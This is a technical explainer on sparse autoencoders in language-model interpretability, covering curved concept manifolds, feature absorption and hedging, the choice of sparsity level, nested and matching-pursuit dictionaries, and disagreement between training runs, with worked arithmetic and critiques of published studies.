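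For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only one latent may be active. If we rebuild (3, 2) with the first atom, the squared error is 4. With the second it is 9, so the first is better. If we stretch the second axis by 2, the vector becomes (3, 4) and the errors become 16 and 9, so the second atom is better. The choice of coordinates has changed which concept we leave out, even though we could adjust the rest of the model to keep its outputs the same.

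An SAE trained with this loss therefore favours concepts that move activation vectors a long way. If a concept moves them only slightly, omitting it adds little to the loss, even if it strongly affects the next token. The causal inner product would weight the errors differently, but it also depends on assumptions, and its justification applies only to the last layer.

SpaDE relies on the Euclidean metric in its encoder as well. If we stretch the activation space, we can adjust the weights of a ReLU or TopK encoder to keep all its latents the same. We generally can't do the same by adjusting SpaDE's prototypes, because stretching the space changes which prototypes are closest.

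Without the sparsity penalty, we could replace the atoms with weighted sums of one another and adjust the latents to keep the reconstruction the same. Penalizing each latent separately rules out almost all such changes, except reordering the latents and flipping their signs. Requiring the latents to be non-negative rules out the sign flips too.

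## What happens to a curved concept in a sparse autoencoder?

Each atom of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a single direction, but language models represent days, months and character counts along curves. An SAE can still rebuild a curve by combining several atoms. The limit on active latents and the sparsity penalty influence how many atoms the SAE uses and whether the same atoms stay active along the whole curve.

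### How many atoms does a circle need?

Suppose a concept's activation vectors fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the dictionary has $m$ atoms at equal angles around it. If only one latent may be active, reconstruction is worst halfway between neighboring atoms, at an angle of $\pi/m$ from each. The best multiple of either atom misses such a point by $\sin(\pi/m)$. If two latents may be active and there are at least three atoms, the atoms on either side of a point reconstruct it exactly, as in the earlier example with four atoms.

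| Atoms | Worst error with one active latent | Average sum of latents with two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

With two active latents, extra atoms don't improve the reconstruction, but they still lower the sum of the latents, which is the usual sparsity penalty. A point midway between two neighboring atoms needs latents of 1 and 1 when there are three atoms, but only about 0.5 and 0.5 when there are 32. Unlike a limit on the number of active latents, this penalty therefore favors continuing to add atoms to the circle, though the gain soon becomes tiny.

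Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both effects. Suppose a concept fills a patch of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and at most $k$ latents may be active, with $k < d$. To keep every error below a small $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$C\,(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For a four-dimensional concept with one active latent, the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. The bound doesn't cover a thin curve that winds through many dimensions, such as the one for character counts, because it doesn't fill a patch of a sphere.

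Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that even when perpendicular atoms already span the concept's subspace, another atom can lower the average loss under the sum penalty. They assume that the latents always take the best possible values, and they don't extend the claim to TopK. In an SAE for Mistral 7B, they selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation.

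### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask when an SAE keeps a curved concept together. A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved set of activation vectors along which a concept's value changes continuously. They model an activation vector as a sum of points on a few such manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

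where $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. A text about a Monday in March might contribute one point from the circle of days, one from the circle of months, and a few points for other concepts. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this additive mixture of manifolds becomes the sparse sum that SAEs assume. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks fit the model exactly.

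Bhalla and colleagues write $k_i$ for the dimension of the flat space that manifold $i$ occupies, which is 2 for a circle. They then distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, one fixed group of at most $k_i$ atoms rebuilds every point of the manifold to within a small error.
- In shattering, different atoms cover different stretches with little overlap. For example, each of 32 atoms might be active alone on its own 11-degree arc of a circle.
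- In dilution, many atoms cover overlapping stretches. If each of the 32 atoms is active over 90 degrees, eight of them are active at every point.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which many latents share one manifold and each is active on part of it. All three arrangements can have low reconstruction error.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from low error under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ atoms that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional space, and the absolute cosine between any two atoms in the whole dictionary must be below

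$$\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

The limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/11 for a six-dimensional space. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting atom, refits, and repeats on what remains.

These conditions are hard for an SAE to meet. Matching pursuit allows negative coefficients, so two atoms can rebuild a whole circle. With non-negative latents, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three atoms. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart have pairwise cosines of −1/2, which exceeds the limit of 1/3 in absolute value. Opposite atoms, with a cosine of −1, exceed it further. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible in principle, but gives little reason to expect it from a standard SAE.

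SpaDE uses prototypes instead of directions, and a prototype near the data has to represent a whole combination, such as "Monday in March". Covering every day and month therefore takes 84 prototypes, one for each pair, instead of 19, one for each day and each month. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and the second always contributes a vector of at least some length $\delta$, every accurate prototype is about $\delta$ or more away from the first manifold. The prototypes cover the combined shape without separating its parts, so Bhalla and colleagues limit the rest of their analysis to SAEs that add directions.

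### A benchmark with known shapes

To test these ideas, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, rescaled all 48 to the same average size, and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active latents.

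For each manifold, they picked the $k_i$ atoms that best explained its contribution, set the other latents to zero, and measured how much of the manifold's variance remained. This score was highest with about four active latents and fell with fewer or more. As they allowed more active latents, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution, in which many redundant latents were active at each point.

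I doubt that the peak at four active latents is capture in the strict sense. The eight kinds of shape occupy about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four shapes in a data point would take about ten active latents, and an SAE limited to four has only one for each shape. The fall below four also rests on a single setting, three. The 48 flat spaces overlap because Bhalla and colleagues placed them at random, but they have 126 dimensions altogether and 128 are available, so an SAE doesn't have to represent more dimensions than the space has.

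### Curves in Llama 3.1

The same group looked for curves in Llama 3.1 8B by varying one value in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". At layer 19, days formed a circle, years formed a helix, and about 900 colours formed a bowl-like surface with hue varying around it. When they moved the activation vector from one temperature's average to the next along the curve, the model's choice of words such as "cold" and "hot" changed smoothly.

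Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on this layer: standard SAEs with the sum penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of atoms of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. For each manifold, they added atoms to the reconstruction one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured the manifold, the reconstruction would have levelled off after about $k_i$ atoms, but it kept improving well beyond that number. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

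Part of the excess is unavoidable because non-negative latents can need two atoms per dimension. The published curve also averages over manifolds and SAE types, so it can't show whether any SAE captured one of the simpler shapes.

The tiling is easier to see in the individual latents. On the curve of years, each of the top latents was active on only some of the years, its activation changed smoothly along the curve, and the latents overlapped. Most SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit. Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1997" becomes "199" and "7", and the activation vectors came from the last token. A latent that is active every ten years may therefore just detect a token such as "7".

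The temperature latents are easier to interpret as parts of one scale. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its account of the work, Goodfire (the company where most of the researchers are based) reports that a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but someone who read them separately would have no reason to suspect a continuous scale.

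### Grouping latents after training

If many latents share one manifold, we might recover it by grouping those latents. Engels and colleagues found the circles of days and months by grouping atoms with high cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the angle between atoms is a poor way to identify these groups. Two atoms that capture a circle can be perpendicular, just like two unrelated atoms, and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled circle have a cosine of −1. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when those latents are active.

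Counting how often two latents are active together isn't enough, because a third latent can link them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$, given the state of all the others. For example, suppose the coupling is 1 between latents A and B, 1 between B and C, and 0 between A and C, and every $h_i$ is 0. The correlation between A and B is then 0.76. A and C have a correlation of 0.58, but only because both are linked to B. Fitting the Ising model would give A and C a coupling of 0.

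The signs of the couplings help to distinguish the three arrangements. Latents that capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive. Latents that shatter it exclude one another, so their couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mix of positive and negative couplings. To find groups, the researchers look for sets of latents with strong couplings, whatever their sign. They then check that the latents in each group vary along only a few dimensions.

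The researchers compared five measures of similarity on the three best latents for each of three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the simple probability that one latent is active given another separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed. The test covered only nine latents, and because the simple probability also worked, it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated Ising model. The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers chose them one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each explained, as they did in the reconstruction test, they would have tended to pick latents whose atoms point in different directions.

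Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unexpected group whose latents trace the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They present this manifold of scientific uncertainty as a hypothesis generated by the method. We would need to steer along the manifold to learn whether the model uses it.

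A group of latents can form a neat shape without representing what the shape suggests. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, whose corners could represent possible states of the context and whose interiors could represent uncertainty between them. But latents that are active together can produce the same shape by covering different parts of one variable, even if the model doesn't represent a mixture of states.

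Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after training unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". It works worst under dilution, which is the state trained SAEs are in, because a latent can then respond to several stretches of a curve or to several concepts, and the mixed couplings don't form clear communities. Goodfire reports that it is developing new designs for finding manifolds, and Dalili and Mahdavi instead build groups of atoms into the SAE from the start.

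### How much of a dictionary can a curve use up?

The usual remedy for missing concepts is a larger dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether the extra atoms would find rarer concepts or just cover common manifolds more finely. They treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among concepts. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

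$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

When a concept is a single direction, one latent removes most of the loss and a second is useless, so the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. When a concept is a manifold, each additional latent may reduce the loss a little more. If the manifold is common enough, that small reduction can outweigh the benefit of representing a rare concept for the first time.

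To calculate the effect, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that each concept's loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of concepts found. In one simulation, the most frequent concept was a manifold with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

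Results from trained SAEs are mixed. With ReLU SAEs, adding latents kept reducing the loss up to dozens of latents for a circle and at least 10,000 for higher-dimensional spheres. But when Michaud and colleagues let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional concept, roughly one for each dimension's positive direction and one for its negative. They consider this the strongest argument against the danger that SAEs will spend too many latents on curved concepts. Engels and colleagues had found this variation in distance in real models, where the circles of days and months looked more like cones.

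The half-space receptive fields of ReLU latents probably explain the difference. Suppose a latent is active within 22.5 degrees of its atom at radius 1. The same threshold activates it within about 62 degrees at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5, so it can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every radius. A finer tiling would have a lower penalty if the encoder could compute the best latents, as Dalili and Mahdavi assume, but a ReLU encoder is limited to half-spaces. Michaud and colleagues saw the same early plateau with JumpReLU, whose receptive fields are also half-spaces. They didn't test TopK, which selects latents mainly by direction and might still tile the curve.

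Real SAEs don't settle the question either. The 77 latents for month names in Mistral far exceed the four that this plateau predicts for a circle, though some may represent other properties of the words. Michaud and colleagues looked in Gemma Scope for dense tilings, where neighbouring atoms should have cosines close to 1, and found few. In one of these SAEs, they examined the latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97, and found that the neighbour did not activate once across more than 250 million tokens. This check would miss coarser tilings, since neighbours among eight atoms evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine of only 0.71.

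We also don't know $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for language models. Michaud and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly the activity of Gemma Scope latents falls from the most to the least frequent. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would have to be negative. They leave open whether real SAEs waste atoms in this way.

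### Unstable atoms and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues think curved concepts explain why different training runs find different atoms and why steering with a single latent often works badly, which are two common complaints about SAEs. Their explanation for the differing atoms is plausible for a circle, where we can rotate a whole set of atoms without changing the loss. When they compared different SAEs on Llama, the atoms matched poorly, but the latents matched well on points from a single manifold. We would expect the latents to match to some extent anyway, because any SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately must have latents that depend on the position along it.

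Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random initialisation. Atoms that rarely reappeared in other runs were concentrated in a subspace that did reappear. In artificial data where 20 of 100 concepts shared a plane, the SAEs also recovered the plane more reliably than the individual concepts in it. This supports the idea that different training runs can learn different atoms for the same region.

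The evidence that curves cause the instability is weaker. The unstable atoms in GPT-2 had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, whereas the days of the week lie in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues count two atoms as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, so four or more atoms spaced evenly around a circle would look stable in their test however far they rotated. And SAEs with the sum penalty had almost no unstable atoms on the same activations, although a circle leaves their atoms just as free to rotate.

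The geometry predicts how steering will combine two days. If the days are equally spaced around a circle, adding Friday's vector to Tuesday's gives a vector that points halfway between Wednesday and Thursday and is only 45% as long as either one. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the SAE study, tested a related effect in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They moved activation vectors between the averages for two days, either in a straight line or along a fitted curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words unrelated to the days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

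Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model's estimate of the mean of a distribution. Straight-line steering pushed the outputs far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer. These experiments show that curvature can make straight-line steering go wrong. But both kinds of path in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment end at the same average, so a straight line is no worse if we only want to replace Tuesday with Friday. They also steered between averages instead of with single SAE latents, so they didn't test how much of the trouble with single latents comes from curvature.

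## Why do broad concepts split or go missing in a dictionary?

A small dictionary may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. We lose little if the narrower latents together cover the broad concept. We lose more if a latent still seems to represent the broad concept but doesn't activate on some of its examples. Curvature can cause some of the splitting, since many latents may each cover part of one curved concept. But both problems also occur when every concept is a single direction, because of how training treats concepts that occur together.

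### The arithmetic of absorption

Every word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a". Suppose the model represents "begins with a" by a vector $f_1$ and adds a perpendicular vector $f_2$ if the next letter is "b", both of length 1. The activation vector is then $f_1$ for "apple" and $f_1 + f_2$ for "about". Two dictionaries rebuild both words exactly:

| Atoms | Latents for "apple" | Latents for "about" | Active latents for "about" |
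|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The second dictionary is sparser, so training favors it. Its first atom is still exactly the direction for "begins with a", but the corresponding latent doesn't activate on "about". This is called feature absorption, because the specific atom now includes the general concept's direction. As a result, the general latent detects words that begin with "a" but not with "ab".

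Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and were the first to demonstrate it. They also proved that an SAE can move towards absorption gradually, because the child atom can carry any share $\delta$ of its parent, from 0 to 1:

$$f_1 + f_2 = (1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1).$$

The parent's encoder vector becomes $f_1 - \delta f_2$, which gives 1 for "apple" and $1 - \delta$ for "about". The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If a fraction $p_{10}$ of inputs has only the parent concept and $p_{11}$ has both, the average sum of the latents is

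$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so the sparsity penalty pushes $\delta$ towards 1. The formula ignores the rule that atoms have length 1. Under that rule, the child's latent has to grow to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum for "about" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. The sum still falls steadily, so the penalty still pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE absorbed the first into the second. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty, did the same in a similar test with 12 concepts. Absorption lets it use one more active latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

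Absorption can also be partial. In another test, the strength of the parent concept varied while the child's stayed at 1:

| Parent's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit the identity with $\delta \approx 0.78$. The child atom always supplies about 0.78 of the parent, and the parent's own latent adds the rest.

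### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept with known labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few example words and their first letters, followed by a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at the new word and found the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

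These latents did not match the probes' accuracy in any of the Gemma Scope SAEs. One latent at layer 3 had an F1 of 0.81 for "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. The atom for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main atom's, but its latent's activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction.

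Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly lowered the logit of the correct letter relative to the others, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the atom before zeroing the latent. So the model was using the "S" information, and the SAE had stored it in the atom for "short".

They counted a word as absorbed if the probe was right, none of the main latents for the letter activated, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the fraction of words the probe gets right that are absorbed. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. The measure is conservative because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share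 the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to the end of the prompt.

The same experiments distinguish absorption from harmless splitting. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for capitalized words and one for uncapitalized words. A probe using both did much better than one using either alone, so a researcher could find the two latents and combine them. The exceptions caused by absorption are harder to find because they look arbitrary.

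First letters may be an especially favourable case for absorption. In early layers, the activation vector depends largely on the current token, so a single atom for a common word can reconstruct much of the vector, including the information about spelling. We can't assume the same rates for concepts that depend on a whole passage, but the arithmetic applies whenever one concept implies another. The examples a latent misses would matter a great deal if we were using it to monitor a model for bias or deception. Steering is also harder because some of the concept is now in other latents, even though the parent atom keeps the right direction. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by replacing one letter's latent with another's, some words changed completely and others not at all.

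### Dictionaries with too few latents

A smaller dictionary would have no room for a separate "ab" atom, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that shrinking the dictionary causes a different problem, called hedging. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of that concept into the atom of a correlated concept.

Suppose 20% of inputs contain only $f_1$, 5% contain both $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the SAE has a single atom. If the atom is $f_1$, the SAE misses $f_2$ on the 5% of inputs that contain it, and the average squared error is 0.050. If the encoder and decoder have no constant terms, the best atom points along $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$, which lowers the error to 0.038. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with these frequencies, the trained atom contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$.

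A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the atom for one picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty doesn't prevent that either. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered two correlated concepts correctly, provided neither implied the other. If one does imply the other, a second latent leads to absorption:

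| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |
| Concepts affected | One implies the other | Any correlated concepts |
| Error | Parent's encoder and child's atom | Encoder and atom of the same latent |

The researchers measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old atom had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with a copy of the SAE trained on the same text without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected for random atoms. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it hadn't reached zero at 65,536. In one SAE, an added latent responded to links to style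 sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most was for the "rel" attribute, which appears mainly in such links.

Chanin and colleagues attribute any such movement to hedging, since absorption leaves the parent's atom unchanged. But atoms that tile a curve would also move if another were added, because they would spread out again. The measure may therefore reflect curvature as well as hedging.

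### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an SAE also learns wrong atoms when it has enough latents in total but allows too few to be active at once. Suppose two perpendicular concepts each occur alone on 20% of inputs and together on another 20%, and only one latent may be active. With the correct atoms, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the SAE loses one concept whenever both are present, so its average error is 0.20. If we replace $f_2$ with an atom along $f_2 + 0.62 f_1$, the error falls to 0.08. The SAE rebuilds $f_2$ less accurately when it occurs alone, but much more accurately rebuilds the two concepts together.

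If the sparsity limit lets the SAE use too many latents at once, the limit no longer rules out mixed atoms. For example, the SAE can rebuild $f_1$ alone from the mixed atoms $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$ by adding half of each.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were active on average. BatchTopK SAEs found the correct atoms when they also had 11 active latents on average. With 18, many atoms were still correct, but with 5, every atom was a mixture. At 5 active latents, the mixed atoms had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct atoms had an error of 4.88. The usual plots of reconstruction error against sparsity would therefore lead us to reject the correct dictionary. Hindupur and colleagues had already objected that such plots don't show how well an SAE finds concepts.

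Correcting the limit on active latents later in training isn't always enough. SAEs that started with a limit of 20 and decreased to 11 found the right atoms, but those that started at 2 and increased to 11 didn't fully recover.

We don't know how many concepts are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms, since atoms that contain parts of the same concepts will overlap. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Near that L0, the latents also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks that limits each probe to a few latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use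 are too sparse.

I think the evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence for an L0 of 200. The cosine measure assumes that the true directions hardly overlap, but related concepts may well have overlapping directions in the model. The measure also had a broad minimum on Gemma-2-2B, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values. The best L0 also depends on the task. In *A is for Absorption*, the single latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half.

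Even a single SAE may not have one correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed active too often and others not often enough. This could explain why JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK at high L0.

### Are the atoms basic units?

The atoms may depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use two methods to argue that no size gives a complete list of basic concepts.

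The first method, stitching, combines latents from SAEs of different sizes. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had missed some information. Leask and colleagues conclude from stitching that SAE dictionaries are incomplete.

The second method trains another SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild each atom of the first SAE from a few more basic vectors. In an example from earlier work by some of the same researchers, an atom for "Einstein" separated into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues found that the atoms of large SAEs often break down into combinations of atoms from smaller SAEs.

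Absorption would produce this result, since an atom equal to $f_1 + f_2$ should separate into $f_1$ and $f_2$, so meta-SAEs might help us find absorbed concepts. But a decomposition doesn't show that the parts are more basic to the model. A meta-SAE favors sparse sums, like any other SAE, and the atoms of small SAEs are most affected by hedging. If a small SAE's "physicist" atom is roughly an average over physicists, we can always write "Einstein" as that average plus a remainder, however the model represents him.

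Leask and colleagues suggest either choosing a dictionary size to suit the task or looking for basic units by other methods. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they predict that general concepts lost as dictionaries grow will return in still larger ones.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, try to keep general concepts by changing the loss. They put the latents in order and require the first few to rebuild the activation vector alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. With group sizes $m$ and reconstructions $\hat x_m$, the main part of the loss is

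$$\sum_m \beta_m \lVert x - \hat x_m \rVert^2,$$

where every weight $\beta_m$ is 1 in the original design.

Suppose the first group contains only the latent for "begins with a". If absorption keeps it inactive on "about", the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, the error is 1. The extra term therefore penalises absorption. But the first group is also a very narrow SAE, and as we saw, the best single atom for these two concepts is a mixture of them. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

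Hedging adds some of the child concept to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by changing the groups' weights. In artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, giving the first group a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight balanced the errors for all three.

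They then trained SAEs with five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Multiplying the weight by 0.75 for each step inward, down to about 0.32 for the smallest group, worked better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several measures. These included classification with a few latents and a test of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others alone. Absorption also stayed low. However, larger weights on the inner groups did better on a related test, which removes an unwanted concept such as gender from a classifier of professions. The researchers expected the two removal tests to agree and don't fully understand why they didn't.

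The inner groups also restrict the full dictionary. The ordinary loss measures only the complete reconstruction, so adding requirements for the inner groups can't improve the best achievable complete reconstruction and will usually make it somewhat worse.

### Choosing atoms one at a time

In 2025, Costa and colleagues proposed matching-pursuit SAEs, which change the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder computes every latent from the same activation vector. Matching pursuit selects the dictionary atom that has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Later choices can therefore depend on earlier ones, which suits a concept that adds detail to a more general one.

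Suppose the activation vector is $3f_1 + 0.5f_2$, and the dictionary also contains an unrelated atom $g$ whose cosine is 0.3 with $f_1$ and 0 with $f_2$. The dot products with $f_1$, $f_2$ and $g$ are 3, 0.5 and 0.9. A TopK encoder that uses the atoms as its weights and keeps two latents would select $f_1$ and $g$, and miss the weaker concept, $f_2$. Matching pursuit selects $f_1$ first and subtracts $3f_1$. The remainder has a dot product of 0.5 with $f_2$ and 0 with $g$, so it correctly selects $f_2$ second.

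Matching pursuit can also make a wrong choice early on. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, 2) can be built from the first two alone. But its dot product with the third is the largest, at 2.2, so matching pursuit starts there. It then has to add −0.32 of the first atom and 0.24 of the second to correct the result, so it uses three atoms instead of two. The steps also have to run one after another, so choosing 50 atoms takes about 50 rounds of comparison instead of one.

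Choosing atoms in sequence doesn't remove the reason for absorption either. If the dictionary contains an atom along $f_1 + f_2$, matching pursuit will choose it first for "about", reconstruct the vector in one step and leave the latent for "begins with a" inactive. With separate atoms it needs two steps, so a limit on the number of steps still favors absorption.

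## Do two dictionaries trained on the same model agree?

If an SAE lists the concepts that a model uses, training it twice on the same activations should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

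### Changing only the seed

Atoms come in no particular order, so atom 12 in one dictionary needn't correspond to atom 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired atoms across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

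Two SAEs trained on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens of training data, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but it had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its partner in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

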